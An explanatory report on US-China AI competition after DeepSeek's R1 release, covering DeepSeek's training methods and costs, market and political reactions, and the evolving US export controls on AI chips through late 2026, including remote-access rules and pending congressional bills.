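# US-China competition in AI since DeepSeek: state strategies, evidence and security consequences

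## What did DeepSeek's release in January 2025 change?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to the chips these systems need. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that came close to the best American one in mathematics and programming. It published the model and an account of its methods. Within a week Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, had a record fall in market value, and people in both countries were arguing about whether the restrictions worked.

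### Chips, compute and models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a list of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the computer works through trillions of tokens and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference takes far less computing for each answer, but it continues for as long as people use the model.

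Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplications that can be done in parallel. AI chips, many of them descended from graphics processors (GPUs), do huge numbers of these at once. A large model needs far more than one chip, so data centres link thousands together, and how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one runs. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design such chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The computing power used to train and run models is called compute. More compute has produced better models so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws, which is why governments began to make policy on chips.

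Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading American ones, and Meta also trains large models. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the start-ups Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer of AI chips. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a 2026 Just Security article that argues for sanctions.

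OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the weights, the models' trained parameters, secret. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further, and DeepSeek cannot recall them. V3's licence excludes military use and a few other purposes, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that by September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a public library of models.

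### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose business paid for the research, according to Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. R1 is the second stage of work that began with V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

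V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one eighteenth, to process each token. Other companies had already used this design, called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the whole of every layer. V3 splits its largest layers into blocks called experts, and a small trained component called the router picks 8 of 256 for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. Shared experts also process every token. This design reduces the arithmetic, and so the cost, of both training and inference. It does not reduce the memory needed, because a machine running V3 must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

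R1 is a reasoning model, a newer type that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released a prominent one, o1, in 2024 but kept its training methods secret. DeepSeek published its own methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its V3 base model by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and runs the code written for a programming problem against tests. The model earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a further reward for using the required format, but its reasoning was not graded.

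The method, group relative policy optimisation, compares answers within a group. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training program scores each of them:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, limiting the size of each step. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. The older standard method needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's method saves compute by not using one.

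Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of R1-Zero, a first version of the model, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to check and revise its own steps. But the answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, added a round of ordinary training on about 800,000 selected samples, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. DeepSeek acknowledges that the approach depends on a reliable checker, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

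In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and contest programming but worse in factual knowledge. DeepSeek used OpenAI's scores for o1 because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
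| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek also used R1's output to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. American companies accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models, but DeepSeek denies that R1's reasoning came from them.

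### The 5.6 million dollar figure

The most widely repeated figure, a cost of $5.576 million to train V3, comes from the V3 report. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is equivalent to running all 2,048 chips continuously for about 57 days.

Turning V3 into R1 added little to the cost. In a later version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that this stage took 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for preparing data. At the same $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000, which brings the total for the two stages to about $5.9 million. Some early coverage, including *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), attributed the whole sum to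 R1.

DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3 are believable. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million for a model with V3's size and training data, which suggests that DeepSeek worked within the known scaling laws. The reported dollar cost is less certain. The same formulas give a lower figure, $2.9 million, because they assume cheaper compute.

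More importantly, the sum covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek's report said at the time that it excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, but the public mostly missed this caveat, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* pointed out. Sceptics cited in *How DeepSeek Did It* said the sum also left out salaries, data collection and labelling, and failed runs. It excludes the purchase of the chips too, because DeepSeek priced the hours as if it had rented them. Estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The American figure usually used for comparison was no more exact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much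 more" than $100 million, and OpenAI has given no detailed figures for any model.

Whether DeepSeek acquired its chips legally depends on their type and when they were acquired. In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling China its A100 and the more powerful H100. Nvidia then designed the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, for the Chinese market and sold it there until a second rule, issued in October 2023, barred it too. Nvidia has confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s arrived before that restriction took effect. DeepSeek also disclosed in 2025 that it owns A100s, which Chinese buyers could lawfully import until October 2022, and that it used them for preparatory experiments with a smaller model. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s procured after the controls began, but Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully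 acquired H800s, as CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* recounts.

### The reaction

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. By 27 January, its free chatbot had passed ChatGPT to top Apple's US app store, as DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the biggest one-day loss by any company in US history according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. US stocks together lost more than $1 trillion.

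Investors had valued Nvidia on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying ever more chips, and DeepSeek's cheap model put that in doubt. But cheaper AI could also increase total demand for chips if people found enough new uses for it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. *DeepSeek* (Nusca, 2025) carried that argument the next morning. Nvidia also defended itself by saying that inference "requires significant numbers" of its chips.

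A week into his second term, President Donald Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be a "wake up call" for American industry, which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also called the news "a positive", since the US might find the same solution and avoid "spending billions and billions" (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Trump had just repealed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that R1 proved the decision right because Biden's safety rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own.

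Days before the sell-off, Trump had announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion plan for data centres that would need vast numbers of Nvidia chips. On the day of the sell-off, he threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that the plan and the tariffs were "in clear tension".

China's leaders noticed DeepSeek before the markets did. On the day of R1's release, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected comments on the draft Government Work Report, the government's annual statement of policy, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), published on a Hangzhou government website. No other maker of language models was represented, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*. The final report, in March, reaffirmed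 the AI+ programme. Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the drafting group, said the aim was to combine China's digital capabilities with its manufacturing strength and the size of its market, according to PolicyCN's summary, *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*.

### Two lessons about export controls

Within days of R1's release, people drew opposite conclusions from it about US export controls. These rules require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain countries or companies.

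One interpretation of the release was that US export controls on chips had failed. The controls were meant to hold China back, but a Chinese company with second-best chips had nearly caught up at a small fraction of the reported American cost. In December, Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had said that V3's level of capability was supposed to require clusters of closer to 16,000 chips; DeepSeek had used 2,048. Some critics went further, arguing that the controls had backfired because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to innovate. DeepSeek had also given away the weights and described the method, so no later rule about chips could undo the release.

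The other view was that the controls mattered more than ever. The H800s were legal when Nvidia delivered them, so R1 showed what a Chinese company could do under the 2022 rules, before the stricter 2023 rules had much time to take effect. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%. He expected it to take another year or two for them to have a serious effect, as American data centres filled with newer chips. DeepSeek had named access to chips as its biggest bottleneck.

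Defenders of the controls also argued that efficiency does not make chips less valuable, because American companies can apply DeepSeek's published methods to a much larger stock of chips. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said there were "all sorts of ways of turning compute into better performance" and that American companies were better placed to use them.

Much of this disagreement is about two factual questions that nobody could settle in January 2025. One is whether better methods replace compute or make it more valuable. The other is whether a growing gap in chips would eventually lead to a growing gap in models.

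### What each government wanted before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. BIS (2023) restated its reasons in the follow-up rule of October 2023, arguing that advanced chips help China to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly because AI models trained on the chips can improve the designs. It also stated as fact that China wanted these models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

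BIS described this policy as limited, "focused on key, cutting-edge technologies", and said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade. But the same document cites a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. So the United States aimed from the start both to deny China military uses of the technology and to stay ahead of China. BIS also avoided a long notice period because, it said, a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts.

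Biden paired the controls with subsidies for domestic chip factories. Just before leaving office in January 2025, he added the diffusion rule, which was meant to close indirect routes to China by limiting how many advanced American chips most countries could buy. Trump had not yet said what he would do with the rule when R1 appeared. His stated approach was to secure American dominance through deregulation. Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's success called that approach into question within days.

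China's State Council set out a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American intelligence agencies judged in their 2025 threat assessment, quoted by Just Security, that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by that year. The programme under way when R1 came out was more about using AI than overtaking other countries. Beijing had introduced AI+ in the 2024 Government Work Report to spread the technology through the economy, and local governments were working on their own initiatives.

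## What has the United States barred China from buying?

The United States has never banned all sales of AI chips to China. It sets performance limits, and since January 2025 the government has changed its rules for chips above those limits several times. As of early December 2026, Chinese companies cannot in practice buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, because BIS refuses licences for them by default. Suppliers can apply for a licence to sell Chinese companies the older H200. A rule in force since 19 November also requires a licence for foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Congress is close to writing some of these limits into law.

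### How a control works

Whether a chip needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, in which entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. It also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and treats Macau like a D:5 country.

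Some restrictions depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations, including Huawei, that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Since November 2023 the chip rules have also required a licence for shipments to a company outside China, such as one in Malaysia, if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later, after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that change until 9 November 2026.

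The exporter applies for the licence, and BIS decides together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each rule sets a review policy for these decisions. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing any performance limit, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

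TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule about goods leaving the United States would not cover most of them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of US technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory that made it is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory, including TSMC's, uses American machines and design software. The licence requirement therefore applies to a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Shanghai and to one that a dealer in Singapore resells.

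### Total processing performance

The 2022 rule tested the speed of a chip's links to other chips, which is why Nvidia could still sell the H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and introduced total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give the same result:

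989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Where the results differ, BIS uses the highest. Manufacturers often advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. BIS uses the "dense" speeds, which assume no skipping.

A data-centre chip comes under 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800. The A100, at about 5,000, is just above that limit. Weaker chips can also come under 3A090 if their performance is high for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips into the equivalent of a large one. BIS measures this as performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs a licence if its density is at least 1.6, and a chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs one if its density is at least 3.2.

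Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under these limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, slightly below 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, slightly below 3.2.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
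| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | under the 2023 limits, but licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 | licence, case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | licence, case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | licence, case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | licence, presumption of denial |

TPP measures only arithmetic. During inference, a chip must also read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and this often takes longer than the multiplication. When it does, the chip's speed depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for inference. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and over 40% more bandwidth. Reasoning models such as R1 made bandwidth more important because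 they generate long chains of working.

### Reversals in 2025

Biden's diffusion rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to preserve the American lead while keeping large clusters of chips away from anyone who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or human rights abuses, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, and embargoed countries would have remained shut out. Companies based elsewhere could have applied for a status that let them buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS set these allowances one generation behind what it thought necessary to train the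 most advanced models. Companies without the status would have shared a national allowance, about 50,000 H100s for most countries. The rule also introduced a control on model weights, but only for the most advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

Chip companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The agency argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

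Because BIS did not repeal the diffusion rule, the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad stayed where the rule had moved it, in a section that BIS was no longer enforcing. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS took a year to answer. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licences for chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule.

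In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, even though the chip was below the 2023 limits. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, which took effect at once and needed no public rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

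In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, down from the 20% he had first asked for. Within four months, the government had gone from treating the H20 as a supercomputer risk to using it in trade talks, though the chip's performance had not changed.

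On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the sales. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin, remained barred. Trump said the decision would support American jobs and taxpayers, and he accused Biden of making companies spend billions on weakened products that nobody wanted.

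### The H200 rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into force on 15 January 2026. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, and the B200 is well over them.

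To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify several things:

- **Supply.** The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and it will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000.
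- **Use.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no such user will get remote access to them.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer screens its own customers and secures its site, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States confirms the performance of each shipment before export, usually from a sample.

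The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would fail that condition. It would also fail the volume cap, which is half of the chip's American sales, because it would have no American sales. The rule thus reverses the incentive BIS created in 2022 and 2023, when companies made weaker versions of their chips for the Chinese market.

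The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting H200s at home than abroad, where American officials could inspect them more easily.

Under one licence condition, a buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name unless BIS agrees, and neither may its customers. Read literally, this bars a cloud customer from publishing open-weight models, as DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do. To enforce the condition, BIS would have to find out which chips trained a published model, and the weights contain no record of that.

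BIS called the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It gave little explanation of how selling H200s would serve that goal, even though it had restricted much weaker chips on national security grounds in 2023. The conditions protect American customers' supply more concretely than they limit China's military, because a supplier can count chips but has to rely largely on the Chinese buyer's word about who uses them.

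The rule does not mention the 25% payment, which the government collects through an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, forbids fees for licence applications. Critics had raised both objections to the 15% deal in August 2025, when the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of chips including the H200 and MI325X, with exemptions for chips that stay in American data centres. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The tariff is due on entry, so it is legally a tax on imports, but in effect it taxes sales to China.

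Permission to sell has not led to lasting sales. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

### Renting chips abroad: the November 2026 rule

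Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent remote access to B200 chips, which they could not buy. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not apply to computing power supplied over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in South-East Asia could therefore run Chinese customers' work on chips that nobody could legally ship to China, and send back the results.

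On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to end China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had temporarily lost his job over the Megaspeed affair, which concerned a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. The rule took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

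Under the remote-access limit, a supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In US export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability. The limit equals about 760 H100s or H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or 333 B200s (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000). The data centre can be in any country, although some early reports, including Johnson's, described the rule as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

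The limit would have stopped DeepSeek from renting the cluster it used to train V3. That cluster had 2,048 H800s, each with about the same TPP as an H100, for a total of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. But training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 760 H800s, about as many as the limit allows, could supply in about five months. The limit therefore slows a training run of V3's size without preventing it. It restricts training runs at the 2026 frontier much more, because they are far larger.

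According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that share resources and balance their workloads over a network. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting its chips among several such data centres. The law firm advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that companies submit comments to BIS on the threshold and on how it adds up TPP. Large cloud companies design their sites to run as one network, so they have the most to lose if BIS interprets linked data centres broadly.

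The control also covers later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and then rents them to Chinese customers above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, whether or not it took part in the original export. Chips built into a foreign-made server are covered too, because the usual exemption in US export law for foreign goods with small amounts of American content does not apply. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, which are a large use of AI chips but have little connection to frontier models.

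Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which in practice means losing their supply of new chips. Goods already in transit have a separate 30-day allowance. The public can comment until 19 January, so BIS could still change the terms before the February deadline.

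Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or European competitor needs one. BIS justifies the exemption on grounds of risk, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in these growing markets. They must still comply with the remote-access limit. The rule also restores the licence requirement that applied before the diffusion rule for two other groups of countries, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Stan adds that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions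 or new licence requirements.

**Chip factories.** The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and order from a foreign factory. A factory cannot always tell what a design is for, or who is behind the company that ordered it. In January 2025, after TSMC-made parts had been found in Huawei's AI processors, the Bureau of Industry and Security shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* requires them to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip.

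They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Otherwise, a trusted factory or packaging company can confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November rule narrows this second route according to where the designer or its parent company is based. The aim is to stop a Chinese company from ordering chips through a design firm in a country such as Singapore.

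Trump's new rule formally repeals most of Biden's diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. BIS had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule eighteen months earlier. The new rule keeps a few parts, notably the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Unlike Biden's rule, it has no national caps and concentrates on Chinese customers and a short list of transit countries. But both administrations ended up regulating data centres far from China, because chips and the computing they provide move easily across borders.

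### The legal objections

Lawyers for the companies affected have questioned several parts of the November rule. The most basic problem is BIS's earlier opinion that renting out computing power is not an export, which companies relied on when they invested billions of dollars in foreign data centres. BIS avoids directly contradicting that opinion by requiring the licence for the chips and making remote access one of the uses that trigger the requirement. The 2018 act clearly covers the export, re-export and transfer of chips. Wiley's lawyers accept that the rule does not entirely overturn the earlier position, but they find that the rule narrows it considerably.

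This answer works well for new shipments, but it is weaker when a data centre that has owned its chips for years signs a Chinese customer, because no chip moves. In that case, BIS relies on its own definition of a transfer, which includes a change in how someone uses an item within the same country.

The rule also describes the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, in terms that Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable". This matters because companies can face penalties for old violations. In its May guidance, BIS had assured genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop what they were already doing. If BIS now treats some of those projects as unlawful from the start, their owners will cite that guidance and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 in their defence. The government says the rule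 closes a way around existing restrictions. In its announcement, BIS spoke of "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, which implies that the two had been treated differently before.

The rule also drew a complaint about procedure, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. US agencies normally have to publish a proposal first. BIS cited the 2018 act, which exempts export controls from that requirement, and it had used the same exemption to loosen the H200 policy in January. The exemption gives the government a strong defense against the complaint, and it also explains how the policy could change direction so often in two years.

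### The bills in Congress

Congress has tried to limit that freedom. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 act covers, which would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority over rented computing. Companies that challenge the November rule could cite the bill as evidence that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is not among the three that congressional leaders have chosen for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, although one of the three also deals with remote access.

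According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 could therefore still be sold case by case, but the president could no longer approve Blackwell sales as he did H200 sales. Faisal also describes the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.

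The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by foreign toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened the bill to let it do so with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

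Congressional leaders had planned since July to attach the bills to the Senate's defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded that the United States should "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The last obstacle in Congress was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), shortly before he chaired a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

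*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reports that all three bills are in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress is on track to pass within days. They will become law only if both chambers pass the defence bill and Trump signs it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but its leaders can remove individual measures late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded congressional leaders to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

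## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese companies get access to restricted American chips in three ways: smugglers bring the chips into China, data centres in other countries rent them out, and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy them. Nobody knows the total. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips now in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what a million H100s need. The Wall Street Journal estimated that renting provides up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power. Smuggling is no longer in dispute, since one American company has pleaded guilty to it and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it on 3 December 2026. The best-known accusation, against the Singapore company Megaspeed, had led to no reported charges by then.

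### Three routes

| Route | Where the chips are | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | China | illegal | illegal |
| Renting | a data centre in another country | largely legal | licence needed above a limit |
| Purchase by a subsidiary | with the subsidiary, outside China | licence needed | licence needed |

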